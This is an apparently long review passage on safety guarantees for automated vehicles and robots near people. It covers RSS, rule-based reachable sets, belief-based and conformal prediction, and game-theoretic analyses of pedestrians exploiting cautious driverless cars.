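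Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, but the model still makes an assumption about how they will act in an emergency. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of someone standing in the road who may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for half a second and then brakes equally hard. That person can move only 50 centimetres, so the car must stay outside a circle of that radius around them. The model therefore treats the person as an adversary for half a second and as a cooperative road user after that.

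This assumption would let many robots in the cafeteria move. A standing person would block a disc of 1 metre radius, including the 0.5 metres used earlier for the two bodies, and the disc wouldn't grow as the robot looked further ahead. At 0.2 people per square metre, 53% of the floor would stay open, compared with 0.05% after two seconds in the unrestricted model. A walking person would block a larger area. A cafeteria also has no lanes or rights of way, so the designer would have to invent the rules. The diners wouldn't know that they were expected to stop within half a second.

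RSS can also assign blame oddly. Under its definitions, a front car that brakes harder than the limit b_lead hasn't responded properly. If b_lead is 8 metres per second squared, a driver who brakes at 9 to avoid hitting a child is at fault for being hit from behind, although most people would blame the car that was following too closely. Regulators could avoid this by choosing a higher limit, but cars would then have to leave longer gaps.

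### Removing illegal manoeuvres from the reachable set

RSS defines distances for particular situations. A group at the Technical University of Munich applies a similar idea to the forward reachable set, starting with everything a road user could physically do and removing what the law forbids. Althoff and Magdici present an early version in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*. They object that a probability of collision, however small, can't prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) points out that both approaches leave out behaviour for which the other party would be solely responsible.

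Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, give the fullest list of what the prediction removes. Some limits are physical. By default, a motor vehicle can't accelerate or brake at more than 8 metres per second squared, or turn more tightly than its steering allows. A pedestrian can't accelerate at more than 1 metre per second squared or move faster than 2 metres per second. Other limits come from the international convention on road traffic. Drivers may not

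- reverse, or make a full turn within their lanes
- leave the road, or use a lane meant for oncoming traffic
- take priority from somebody who has it
- exceed the speed limit by more than 20%, a tolerance that the user can change
- cut in without leaving the automated car a safe distance.

On a multi-lane road, an automated car must assume some limit on when cars in the next lane can swerve across. If it assumed that any of them could do so at any moment, it would have no free space in front.

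The software computes a separate reachable set for each group of limits and keeps only the places that lie in every set. Each set contains every acceptable behaviour, so their overlap does too. If the programmers leave out a traffic rule, the overlap is larger than necessary, which makes the car more cautious but no less safe.

Traffic rules also help with people the car can't see. *Don't double it* (2026) describes early planners that assumed an infinitely long vehicle might come out of a hidden area at top speed. This assumption could cause deadlock in dense traffic. Koschi and Althoff place imaginary road users at the edge of the car's view, but assume they obey the law. In one simulated junction, they assumed an imaginary oncoming car wouldn't turn left across the automated car, which had right of way.

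### Checking the plan and the fallback

The car uses these sets in a safety filter much like the braking planner of Bouraine and colleagues. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the car compares each new path, and the fallback at its end, with the predicted sets. If they overlap, the car adjusts the path and tries again. If no path passes, it carries out the fallback it verified at the previous step.

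A gentler fallback stop makes the car more cautious because it takes longer. Stopping from 50 km/h takes 3.5 seconds at 4 metres per second squared and 6.9 seconds at half that rate. Doubling the time roughly quadruples the region another car could reach by accelerating or braking, so the planner is more likely to reject the path. The 2018 study used 4 metres per second squared as a compromise.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) lets the fallback end in a stop or in any other state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as following the car in front at a safe distance. This suits a motorway, where stopping is itself a hazard.

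The filter checks only the path, so it doesn't matter how the planner found it. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, paired the filter with a planner that took no account of other traffic, and the car still executed only safe paths in critical scenes recorded on city streets. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to a large language model that makes driving decisions. Its guarantee holds for anything other road users do within the assumed traffic rules.

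### When somebody breaks a rule

If a road user breaks one of the limits, Koschi and Althoff's software stops applying that limit to that person. It replaces a broken numerical limit with the measured value plus a margin. For example, if a driver is seen at 1.5 times the speed limit, the software then allows for speeds of up to 1.6 times the limit. It switches off broken rules that have no number, so once a driver has started to reverse, it allows for further reversing. If a car has left the road, the software drops every limit tied to lanes and priority and predicts the car's motion from physics alone.

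The automated car then has less room, because the offender's reachable set has grown. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a page about the group's prediction tool, describes this as a way to ensure that the automated car doesn't cause a collision. But the software can respond only after it detects the offence. If a driver runs a red light two metres in front of the car, the new prediction is correct but comes too late. Koschi and Althoff suggest that the car switch to reducing the harm once a collision is inevitable.

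### What the test drives found

In a car park in November 2018, Koschi and Althoff had a BMW drive at 2 metres per second along paths planned without considering pedestrians. When a person stood in the way, the filter couldn't verify a new path, so the car followed its last verified one and stopped. A few seconds later the person walked away, and the filter verified a new path.

The larger test took place on public roads in and around Munich on one afternoon in March 2019. A BMW drove a 17-kilometre route four times while its software predicted other road users three seconds ahead. Over 29,818 planning steps, it made predictions for 163,715 detected road users and obstacles and 211,863 imaginary ones, counting each again at every step. The planner found a safe path in all but "a few situations", but Koschi and Althoff don't say how many.

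In one of those situations, the software had no information about who had priority, so it allowed for the possibility that an oncoming car would cut across the BMW's lane. Its map also had no lane for a nearby cyclist, so the software treated the cyclist as having left the road and dropped all the lane rules. Gaps in the map can therefore freeze a car that relies on traffic law, even when everyone nearby obeys the law.

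The authorities hadn't approved automated driving for these trips, so the team computed the BMW's paths afterwards from the recordings. Each plan started from the car's recorded position, so a planner that would have got stuck at the first junction could still find a path at the second. The drives are therefore good evidence that the prediction leaves room for a path at most moments, but weaker evidence that a car following these plans could complete a journey.

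They also show how often people, or the sensors' measurements of them, went outside the limits.

| Limit | Share of detections outside it |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicle accelerates or brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Motor vehicle stays within 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.21% |
| Motor vehicle doesn't reverse | 2.01% |
| Motor vehicle stays in its permitted lanes | 2.27% |
| Pedestrian moves no faster than 2 m/s | 5.83% |
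| Pedestrian accelerates at no more than 1 m/s² | 6.91% |
| Cyclist stays in permitted lanes | 31.07% |

Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these violations to measurement error and missing lanes, which is plausible for the extreme cases. The highest pedestrian acceleration recorded was about 7 metres per second squared, more than twice the estimate of 3.09 that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite for the sprinter Usain Bolt. But the average speed recorded after a pedestrian exceeded the limit was 3.4 metres per second, including any safety margin. People can reach that speed by jogging, so a limit of 2 metres per second probably excludes many real pedestrians.

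Pek reports that a BMW executed only safe paths in over a hundred tests, including some in which the planner was set to ignore other traffic. In tests with recorded traffic, Pek found that the filter didn't make the car overly conservative. But recorded drivers can't react to a hesitant car, so such tests may miss some of the trouble it would cause.

### Foreseeable behaviour and the careful driver

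Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers in RSS, but so far industry has done more of this work, through the engineers' association IEEE. IEEE standard 2846, from 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider, and limits them to "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the idea with the question of whether a car should allow for somebody suddenly jumping sideways into the road, or only for what experience suggests.

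Developers still have to choose values for their own models. A companion document, IEEE 3321, recommends ways to choose them for a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds, and check them against the model's output. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment that extends the standard to more scenarios and kinds of road user. The working group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators attend occasionally as observers. Companies whose cars must satisfy the assumptions are therefore also writing them. These companies benefit from assumptions that let their cars move, but they also want to avoid crashes that would shut them down.

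Governments have mostly chosen a different kind of test, which compares the car with a good human driver. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. It requires these systems to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must argue in a structured safety case that their system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they must also monitor its performance on the road and fit every vehicle with a data recorder. The UK government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027.

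Britain's own test is still a draft. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, proposes ten safety principles and sets the minimum standard at the level of "careful and competent" human drivers. This is already the legal benchmark for human driving, and it is higher than the average because the average includes distracted and drunk drivers. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a law firm's summary, gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for responses.

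The draft sets no numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to provide enough data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues looked for a proof for a similar reason. The draft also doesn't list the human actions a car must allow for. A careful driver passes a bus stop without preparing for everyone there to jump into the road, so the standard leaves room for a restricted action set. But the car must anticipate hazards and take particular care around people at greater risk, such as children and cyclists. A manufacturer would therefore struggle to defend a collision with a child on the grounds that the child had no right of way.

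None of the ten principles directly requires the car to make progress. But a car that often stopped for no visible reason might breach the principle on predictable behaviour, which says that cars should act in ways other road users understand.

### Rule-breakers and adjustable numbers

People often break traffic rules, and some of these breaches are foreseeable. Koschi and Althoff concede that pedestrians often ignore the priority of vehicles, and mention an extended prediction that covers people who step into the road. Adding such behaviour back makes the guarantee cover more real streets, but it also enlarges the reachable sets again, which makes the car more likely to freeze.

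Developers can also adjust the numbers until the car moves. In the table of following distances, the required gap ranges from 14 to 65 metres, and the proof holds for each figure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that setting the parameters involves a trade-off between usefulness and how often the assumptions fail. Koschi and Althoff let pedestrians accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in the car park but only 1 by default. Over the 1.6 seconds of the car-park plan, a person starting from rest could cover 2.2 metres under the first limit and 1.3 under the second. Customers therefore learn very little from a company's claim that its driving is "provably safe" unless it publishes its numbers.

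Koschi and Althoff reply that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none, and they think most probabilistic methods offer none. The assumptions are also written down, so other people can test them. An engineer can count how often pedestrians in a city exceed 2 metres per second, and a regulator can ask why the limit isn't higher. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes monitors derived from the formal model that measure how well simulated driving agrees with it. The recorders required by the new UN regulation could supply similar evidence from real roads. A learned planner is much harder to audit in this way because its assumptions about people are spread over millions of parameters.

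This reply works well against hidden tuning, provided that somebody outside the company sees the numbers and the breaches. It does less for a person who steps out in front of a car when the rules let the car's software assume they wouldn't. Whether or not a guarantee with such conditions counts as sound, the conditions can be fitted more closely to the people present. Fixed limits assume the same top speed for a child chasing a ball as for a man asleep on a bench, until somebody breaks a rule.

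## Limits on human behaviour learned during the encounter

A robot can detect that a man on a bench hasn't moved for a few seconds, or that a child has started to run. Several research groups use such observations to decide, many times a second, which human actions the safety check must cover. The robot still plans against the most harmful of those actions.

### From observed steps to an allowed action set

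Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues set out the basic procedure in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*. The designer writes down a few hypotheses about a person, such as the places they might be walking to, and gives every action a probability under each hypothesis. The robot stores a *belief*, which is a probability for each hypothesis, and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the person moves. It then averages the action probabilities over the hypotheses and keeps each action whose score reaches a threshold δ:

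U(z) = { u : P(u | z) ≥ δ }

Here z combines the person's position with the current belief. After this step, the robot ignores the exact probabilities and treats every action in U as possible and every other action as impossible. It then computes the forward reachable set, or solves the pursuit game, for U alone.

Suppose a diner in a cafeteria is going either to the pizza bar on the left or to the cashier on the right. Diners going for pizza step left 80% of the time, straight ahead 15% and right 5%. For diners going to the cashier, the figures for left and right are swapped. If the robot starts with even odds, it gives left and right a probability of 42.5% each and straight ahead 15%, so with a δ of 0.1 it keeps all three. After the diner takes one step left, the robot's belief that the diner is going for pizza rises to 94%. The probability of a step right falls to 9.4%, and the robot excludes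 it. With a δ of 0.05 the robot would never exclude that step, because even a diner who is certainly going for pizza steps right 5% of the time.

The threshold can protect the robot from some mistakes in its model. In one of Bansal and colleagues' simulations, the robot's model contained two possible goals, but the person walked straight between them. An ordinary Bayesian predictor assigned too little probability to the area straight ahead, and the robot collided with the person. With the threshold method, the probability of walking straight ahead was still above the threshold, so the robot kept clear. The team repeated the scenario with a small wheeled robot and a real person. These were demonstrations, so they don't establish how often the method prevents a collision.

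According to Bansal and colleagues, the method needs the robot's belief to assign a probability of at least δ to every action that is in fact at least δ-likely for this person. The predicted region then contains every place the person can reach through such actions. This condition is easier to meet than one that requires the probabilities to be correct. But the designer still has to choose δ, and Bansal and colleagues warn that too high a value makes the predicted region too optimistic.

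### Limits taken from recordings and recent motion

Driggs-Campbell and colleagues took their limits from recordings of ten people making 1,000 lane changes in simulated traffic. For each mode of driving, a program found the smallest region that held a chosen share of the recorded paths. The team calls this region an *empirical reachable set*. They compared its size with that of a generic reachable set for a car at the same speed, and counted how many test paths stayed inside.

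| Mode | Recordings kept | Size relative to the generic set | Test paths that stayed inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane | 100% | 36% | 98% |
| Keeping lane | 90% | 28% | 72% |
| Changing lane | 100% | 89% | 84% |
| Changing lane | 90% | 57% | 68% |

Dropping a tenth of the lane-keeping recordings reduced coverage by 26 percentage points. Most of the extra misses must have been small, because the average cumulative distance outside the region rose only from 0.14 to 0.17 metres. But the program discards paths with extreme steering first, because they take up the most room, and these include the hard swerves that a neighbouring car needs to allow for.

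Probability thresholds have a similar weakness, because they don't account for harm. The man at the soda fountain steps backwards once in a thousand passes, so a δ of 0.01 excludes that step whether it would take him into the robot's path or away from it. The threshold also applies to each moment separately. If a person has an independent 0.5% chance of lunging sideways at each of 50 moments, a δ of 0.01 excludes the lunge every time, even though they lunge at some point in 22% of encounters.

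The planner in *Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) finds a small region, of a fixed shape, that contains every acceleration the other vehicle has shown so far. It uses no probabilities and no earlier recordings. The paper gives the example of a car whose tyres would allow 8 metres per second squared but whose driver stays within 2. After two seconds, the stretch of lane where that car could be is 8 metres long under the driver's limit, instead of 32 under the tyres' limit.

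The experiment consisted of 300 simulations with two model cars in a small arena. One car used the planner being tested, and the other had priority and followed its own plan. The results below are for planners that looked 2.5 seconds ahead.

| Accelerations the planner allowed for | Runs without a collision | Of those, runs finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant velocity) | 40.3% | 100% |
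| All that are physically possible | 98.3% | 65.1% |
| Those in the learned region | 100% | 100% |

The worst-case planner's collisions were with the edge of the arena, because the predicted region left it little room. With a two-second look-ahead, it had no collisions and finished 80% of its runs. With the longer look-ahead, its slowest finished run took 13.75 seconds, compared with 8.75 seconds for the planner using learned limits.

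The learned region starts small and grows as the other car does new things, so the planner is least cautious when it has the least evidence. It adapts only one time step after a new manoeuvre, but it doesn't anticipate the first hard swerve. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee of safety. The other car in these simulations also had no reason to exploit this weakness.

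### When the person stops fitting the model

Koschi and Althoff's software relaxes a legal limit only after somebody has broken it. A *confidence-aware* predictor widens its predictions gradually, as a person's movements become harder to explain. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, built one on a standard model of goal-directed behaviour:

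P(u | x; β) ∝ exp(β Q(x, u))

Q scores how well action u serves the person's presumed goal, for instance as minus the length of the route that begins with u. A person with a large β nearly always takes the best action, while a β of zero makes all actions equally likely. Researchers usually read β as a measure of how rational somebody is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the model fits. In their example, a person walks around spilled coffee that the robot can't detect. Her detour is rational, but the model fits it poorly because it doesn't include the spill. The robot updates its belief about β after each step she takes, and a low β spreads its prediction of her movement in all directions.

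For example, suppose a person is walking towards a distant door and can step forwards, left, right or back. A sideways step makes the route about 1 metre longer, and a step back adds 2 metres. With β = 5, the model gives a forward step a probability of 98.7% and each sideways step 0.7%. With β = 0, each of the four steps has a probability of 25%. If the two values of β start out equally likely, a single sideways step raises the probability of β = 0 to 97%.

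But if the person has already taken ten steps straight towards the door, the odds favour β = 5 by about 900,000 to 1. The person must then take four sideways steps before β = 0 becomes more likely. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by evening out the belief slightly between observations, so that old evidence fades. They also track only about ten values of β, because the update has to be very fast. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this work with hardware acceleration.

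Fisac and colleagues keep the probabilities instead of turning them into a set. Their planner accepts a path if the predicted chance of collision is at most 1%, and they demonstrated it with a small drone flying around a walking person. They assume that people don't react to the robot.

Even a well-designed belief takes time to change. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated the shortest possible time in which such a robot could become 90% sure that its model didn't fit. They simulated a person in a bookshop, and the robot's model assumed that the person was heading for the door. Starting from even odds, the robot needed between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds if the person moved in the most revealing way possible. At the simulated walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, the person covers between half a metre and 1.6 metres in that time.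 The robot took longer if it began with more confidence in its model.

The person's starting place mattered too. In the open space near the door, someone who isn't leaving can walk away from it. In a cramped corner, the shelves leave only a few possible steps, and those are consistent with almost any destination. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore recommend that robots stay more cautious in tight spaces, but a cautious robot is also most likely to freeze there.

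### A monitor that allows for cooperation

A predictor that assumes people ignore the robot will wrongly predict the behaviour of anyone who makes room for it. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a car safety filter that can recognise cooperation. The filter treats the encounter as a game in which one driver, the leader, chooses a course knowing that the other, the follower, will adapt to it.

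The filter solves this game twice, once with the human as leader and once as follower. It compares both solutions with the human's recent driving and updates a joint belief about the person's role and β. It discards every future course of driving with a probability of 0.001 or less, and the extremes of acceleration and steering in the remaining courses become the new limits on the human driver. The filter then looks up the unsafe region for those limits in a bank of precomputed solutions to the worst-case game. If the person's driving fits neither role, β falls, nearly every course is kept, and the filter returns to the full worst case.

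Tian and colleagues simulated 20 encounters for each kind of driver in each of two settings. The table shows how much the filter overrode the car's planner. They define this measure as time steps per run but discuss it as a percentage, which doesn't affect the comparison.

| Setting | Human driver | Overrides, full worst case | Overrides, learned limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Fits the model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
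| Roundabout | Fits it loosely | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Roundabout | Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Motorway | Fits the model | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Motorway | Fits it loosely | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Motorway | Distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither filter had a collision. With the distracted driver, who held the controls constant, the learned limits saved almost nothing, as the designers intended.

Two further tests each removed one part of the model. Without the confidence estimate, the filter overrode the planner much less often for the distracted driver in the roundabout, but the collision rate rose from zero to 25%. The other test kept the confidence estimate but modelled the human as ignoring the robot. Because this model did not predict cooperation, a cooperative driver looked unpredictable, confidence stayed low, and the filter overrode the planner about as often as under the full worst case (24.7 against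 23.3).

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of real drivers, with one car standing in for the robot. The learned limits gave smaller unsafe regions than the full worst case, and the recorded cars entered them less often. As a benchmark, the team computed a region from the exact range of controls that the other driver later used. Even this region required more caution than the real drivers showed, partly because the worst-case game still assumes the other driver will use those controls to cause a crash.

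### Planning for what the robot will learn

All these methods update the robot's belief about the other person during the encounter, but most safety checks assume that this belief won't change over the rest of the plan. A robot that can't yet tell whether an oncoming car will turn must therefore guard against both possibilities for the whole plan, although it will probably know within a second. In *contingency planning*, the robot guards against both only until a branching time, and has a separate plan for each after that.

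Bajcsy and colleagues simulated this at a junction where the robot car wanted to turn left. When the robot car started from even odds and branched after a third of a second, it had too little evidence, and the two cars overlapped by an average of 0.76 metres at their closest. When it waited for the longest it could need to identify the other driver's intention, the average closest gap was 0.55 metres. It also ended 3.4 metres from its goal, compared with 6.9 metres for a planner that guarded against both intentions throughout. The gaps varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.77 metres), so these averages don't rule out individual crashes.

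That longest time is finite only because the calculation excludes actions with a probability below 27% under the other driver's true intention. A driver free to do anything could hide their intention from the robot indefinitely. In another of their simulations, zigzagging concealed a walker's destination for longest. Bansal and colleagues found that deception can also keep a robot needlessly cautious. Their robot initially assigned a 90% probability to a person moving at random. It needed 3.2 seconds to change its estimate if the person walked straight ahead, but 11.2 seconds if they kept to a course 15 degrees off.

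Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, put this kind of misdirection into the safety calculation itself. They take the Isaacs recursion for the pursuit game and add the robot's belief b to the physical state x. Leaving out their terms for reaching a goal and for noise, the equation is

V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u of [ min over d in Û(z) of V(F(z, u, d)) ] }

where z is the pair (x, b). The function F moves everybody forward one step and also updates the belief. Û(z) contains the actions of every type of person to whom the belief gives at least a probability ε. In the calculation, the simulated person can act ambiguously now in order to do harm later. The robot can respond with moves that force the person to reveal their type before it matters.

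In the test, a car approached a person crossing the road, who might be a pedestrian moving at up to 2 metres per second or a Segway rider moving at up to 8. The team ran 1,000 trials with ε at 0.2, then ran a version in which the person could also take actions from a type to which the robot gave a probability as low as 5%.

| Planner | Failures, person within the limits | Mean time | Failures, person outside them | Mean time |
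|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the likeliest type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency plan | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Full worst case | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

While the person stayed within the limits, the new method was as safe as planning for the full worst case and took a quarter less time. When the person exceeded them, it failed about as often as the contingency planner. The safety guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*, that people take an action only if the robot already assigns enough probability to a type of person who might take it. But a Segway rider who has been moving as slowly as a pedestrian can accelerate at any moment, whatever probability the robot has assigned to it. A designer can restore the full guarantee by setting the probability threshold, ε, to zero,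 but the robot then has to guard against both types of person at all times.

### Sets with a stated coverage rate

Values such as δ and ε are guesses until somebody checks them against data. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing a limit that holds at a stated rate. Suppose a robot predicts where people will be in two seconds, and engineers have recorded 99 encounters. They measure how far each person ended up from the predicted spot and sort these errors by size. If the next encounter is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. A circle around the prediction, with a radius equal to the 95th smallest recorded error, therefore has a 95% chance of containing the next person. This is true even if the predictor is poor, but the circle will then be larger.

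The rate is an average over everyone. If one person in twenty is a child, the circles could contain 97% of adults but only 57% of children and still reach 95% overall. A robot that treats the circle as the limit of what people can do would then be least safe around children, who most need protection.

The argument also requires the encounters to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them, including the new one, would not change their joint probability. This fails when people react to the robot. Suppose engineers collect their data with a robot that stays far from everyone. People walk straight past it, so the errors are small and the circle is too. The smaller circle lets the robot drive closer, people start to dodge, and the errors grow beyond anything in the recordings. If the engineers recalibrate with the new data, the circle grows, the robot keeps farther away, and people walk straight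 again.

Most planners that use conformal prediction around people assume that the actions of the robot and the people around it don't change the distribution of encounters, which *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) describes as a standard assumption. Hu points to two papers from 2025 that try to avoid this assumption, one by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues and one by Binny and Dixit. Both adapt conformal prediction to the distribution shift that interaction causes.

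### Certifying a filter where its inference is reliable

Hu, who was also a lead author of *Deception Game*, used conformal prediction in June 2026 to certify a safety filter of that kind without the inference hypothesis. The joint state in the Segway example, which includes the person's possible destinations, has 18 dimensions. That is too many for a grid, so a neural network has to approximate V, and the certificate must allow for errors in the network as well as mistakes about the person.

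The test itself is simple. Engineers simulate N encounters that start inside the filter's safe set and count the failures, k. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing k failures or fewer would be

Σ (i from 0 to k) C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N − i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The certified failure rate is a p large enough to make this chance tiny, here one in 100,000. In 20,000 simulated encounters of up to ten seconds each, against an opponent that had learned to exploit the robot, the filter failed 438 times. This certifies that at least 97.34% of encounters are safe.

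In 338 of those 438 failures, the person took an action outside the set the robot had inferred. The usual remedy is to shrink the safe set everywhere, which restricts the robot even where its inference works well. Hu instead trained a classifier to predict, from the start of an encounter, whether the inference would hold throughout, and certified the filter only for starts that the classifier accepted. Failures fell to 107 in 20,000 runs, which gives a certified safety rate of 99.21%. In Hu's example, shrinking the safe set reached only 98.7%.

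Hu also compared the uncertified filter with a worst-case filter that had no belief about the person. In 1,000 trials against an adversary, the belief-based filter stayed safe in 94.3% and completed the task in 99.8%, while the worst-case filter stayed safe in 77.7% and completed the task in 37.6%. Both of these 2026 filters are neural approximations, so the comparison is weak evidence about exact worst-case solutions, and the exact worst-case planner of 2023 never failed. The comparison does suggest that when engineers can only approximate the game, a shorter list of human actions may make the approximation safer as well as less cautious.

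The certificate is weaker than the theorems that Mitsch and colleagues proved. Their robot is safe against every movement below a top speed, whereas Hu's figure applies to one fixed opponent in one simulated road crossing. Hu plausibly expects gentler opponents to cause no more failures, but a differently trained adversary might expose weaknesses that this one did not. The certificate still relies on the assumption that the filter doesn't change how encounters unfold.

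*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) applies the same idea where nobody can list the possible disturbances. It uses a robot arm that learns from camera images how its surroundings respond to its actions. The method searches for the worst outcome within a set calibrated by conformal prediction, and a separate check excludes outcomes too unlike the training data. A safety filter built this way cut the arm's failure rate from 44% to 13%. The uncertainty came from properties such as friction and weight, which don't change in response to being modelled, so the method would face the exchangeability problem again around people.

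Hu's classifier rejected 4.67% of starting conditions in a separate test. For those encounters, Hu suggests that the system hand control to a human driver, if there is one, or switch to a more conservative filter that doesn't use a belief about the person. A driverless robot can only switch filters, so it may still freeze in front of the people whose behaviour it is worst at predicting.

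## What caution costs on public roads and how people exploit it

People learn how a driverless car behaves while it is learning about them. Someone who has watched it stop for every pedestrian can expect it to stop for them too, so stepping out in front of it seems less risky.

Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, illustrate the problem with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is the car's payoff and the second is the pedestrian's. Saving time is worth 1, losing time is worth −1, and a crash is far worse for both.

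| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Car drives on | 1, −1 | −100, −1,000 |

If the car always yields, the pedestrian's payoff is 1 for walking and −1 for waiting, so they walk every time. On a street full of people who reason this way, the car never gets through. A planner that predicts people will step out can therefore make its prediction come true by always stopping for them.

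Suppose the car yields with probability p. Walking is worth p − 1,000(1 − p) on average, which is better than waiting only if p is above 99.8%. If the car drove on three times in a thousand, a pedestrian who calculated this way would stay on the kerb.

But the threat is hard to make credible. Once somebody is in the road, the car loses 1 by braking and 100 by driving on, so it should brake, and the pedestrian knows this. Human drivers pose a threat without meaning to, because some of them are drunk or not looking. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) argues that this is why pedestrians usually give way to cars even where pedestrians have priority. They can rely on a driverless car to stop, so they can cross "with impunity" wherever it has enough room to brake.

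Millard-Ball therefore expects driverless cars to be slow in dense city centres, and suggests that some trips will shift to walking and cycling. The caution that delays passengers may make streets safer for everyone else. Driverless cars might also cut in front of one another, since each can rely on the other to brake. City planners could respond by fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or they could give more of the street to pedestrians.

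### A small credible threat

Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned the crossing game into a series of rounds, which they call *sequential chicken*. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point along two lines of squares. In each round, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square or two. Each wants to get past the point quickly, but a collision costs both of them far more than a delay. If the car is y squares away and the pedestrian x, the value of their position is

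v(y, x) = value of the game with outcomes v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2), v(y−2, x−1) and v(y−2, x−2)

The four outcomes are the positions they could be in one round later. The best strategy at each distance is a probability of slowing down, found by working backwards from the crossing point. This probability rises as the two get closer but never reaches 1. Once one of them slows down and the other doesn't, the contest is over and the faster one goes first. Fox and colleagues conclude that if position is the only signal of intent, the best strategy for both sides must include some chance of a collision.

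A single round with the payoffs in the table shows why. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the car drives on with probability 2/1,001 and the pedestrian walks with probability 2/101. They collide about once in 25,000 encounters. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was providing 450,000 paid rides a week by December 2025, according to California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*. If each ride included one such encounter, Waymo's cars would hit about 18 people a week.

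Those odds come from treating a crash as unrealistically mild. If a crash were a million times as bad as a delay for each side, the car would have to drive on only twice in a million encounters. But a pedestrian couldn't tell such a car from one that always stops, so the threat would probably deter nobody.

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, agree that programming a car to hit people occasionally would be unethical, and note that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated. They propose milder penalties that the car would impose more often. It could sound its horn, spray water at people who block it on purpose, or drive uncomfortably close to them. They favour the last option, in which the car enters a person's personal space, about 0.45 to 1.2 metres away. This would still conflict with a worst-case safety proof, because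 the car couldn't keep the clearance from a walking person that passive safety requires, except at a crawl.

### Whether pedestrians behave this way

Şahin and colleagues tested the prediction with 36 people, who delivered pizzas in virtual reality and earned points for speed. They chose whether to cross through a gap in traffic or wait until the road was clear. The estimated probability of crossing was 73% when the next vehicle was automated and 26% when a human was driving it.

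Participants could also signal to the human drivers to stop, which worked half the time. When Şahin and colleagues compared only the decisions in which the crash risk was similar for both kinds of vehicle, the difference disappeared (71% against 72%). People were therefore responding to the low risk, not to the absence of a driver. Other people also affected the probability of crossing, which was 38% when participants were alone, 16% when a police officer was present, and 74% when another pedestrian was crossing. The payoff table leaves out these influences, which may be why people don't exploit every polite driver today. But nobody could get hurt in the experiment, and the participants had practised crossing in front of the automated car.

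People who meet such a car for the first time seem to behave differently. For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver in a car-seat costume and filmed 67 pedestrians and cyclists who encountered the apparently empty car on the Stanford campus. Most crossed its path normally. Only two clearly avoided it, by walking around it on a day when the driver was deliberately making it move jerkily. But pedestrians already had priority at the crossing, so they had little to gain by exploiting the car.

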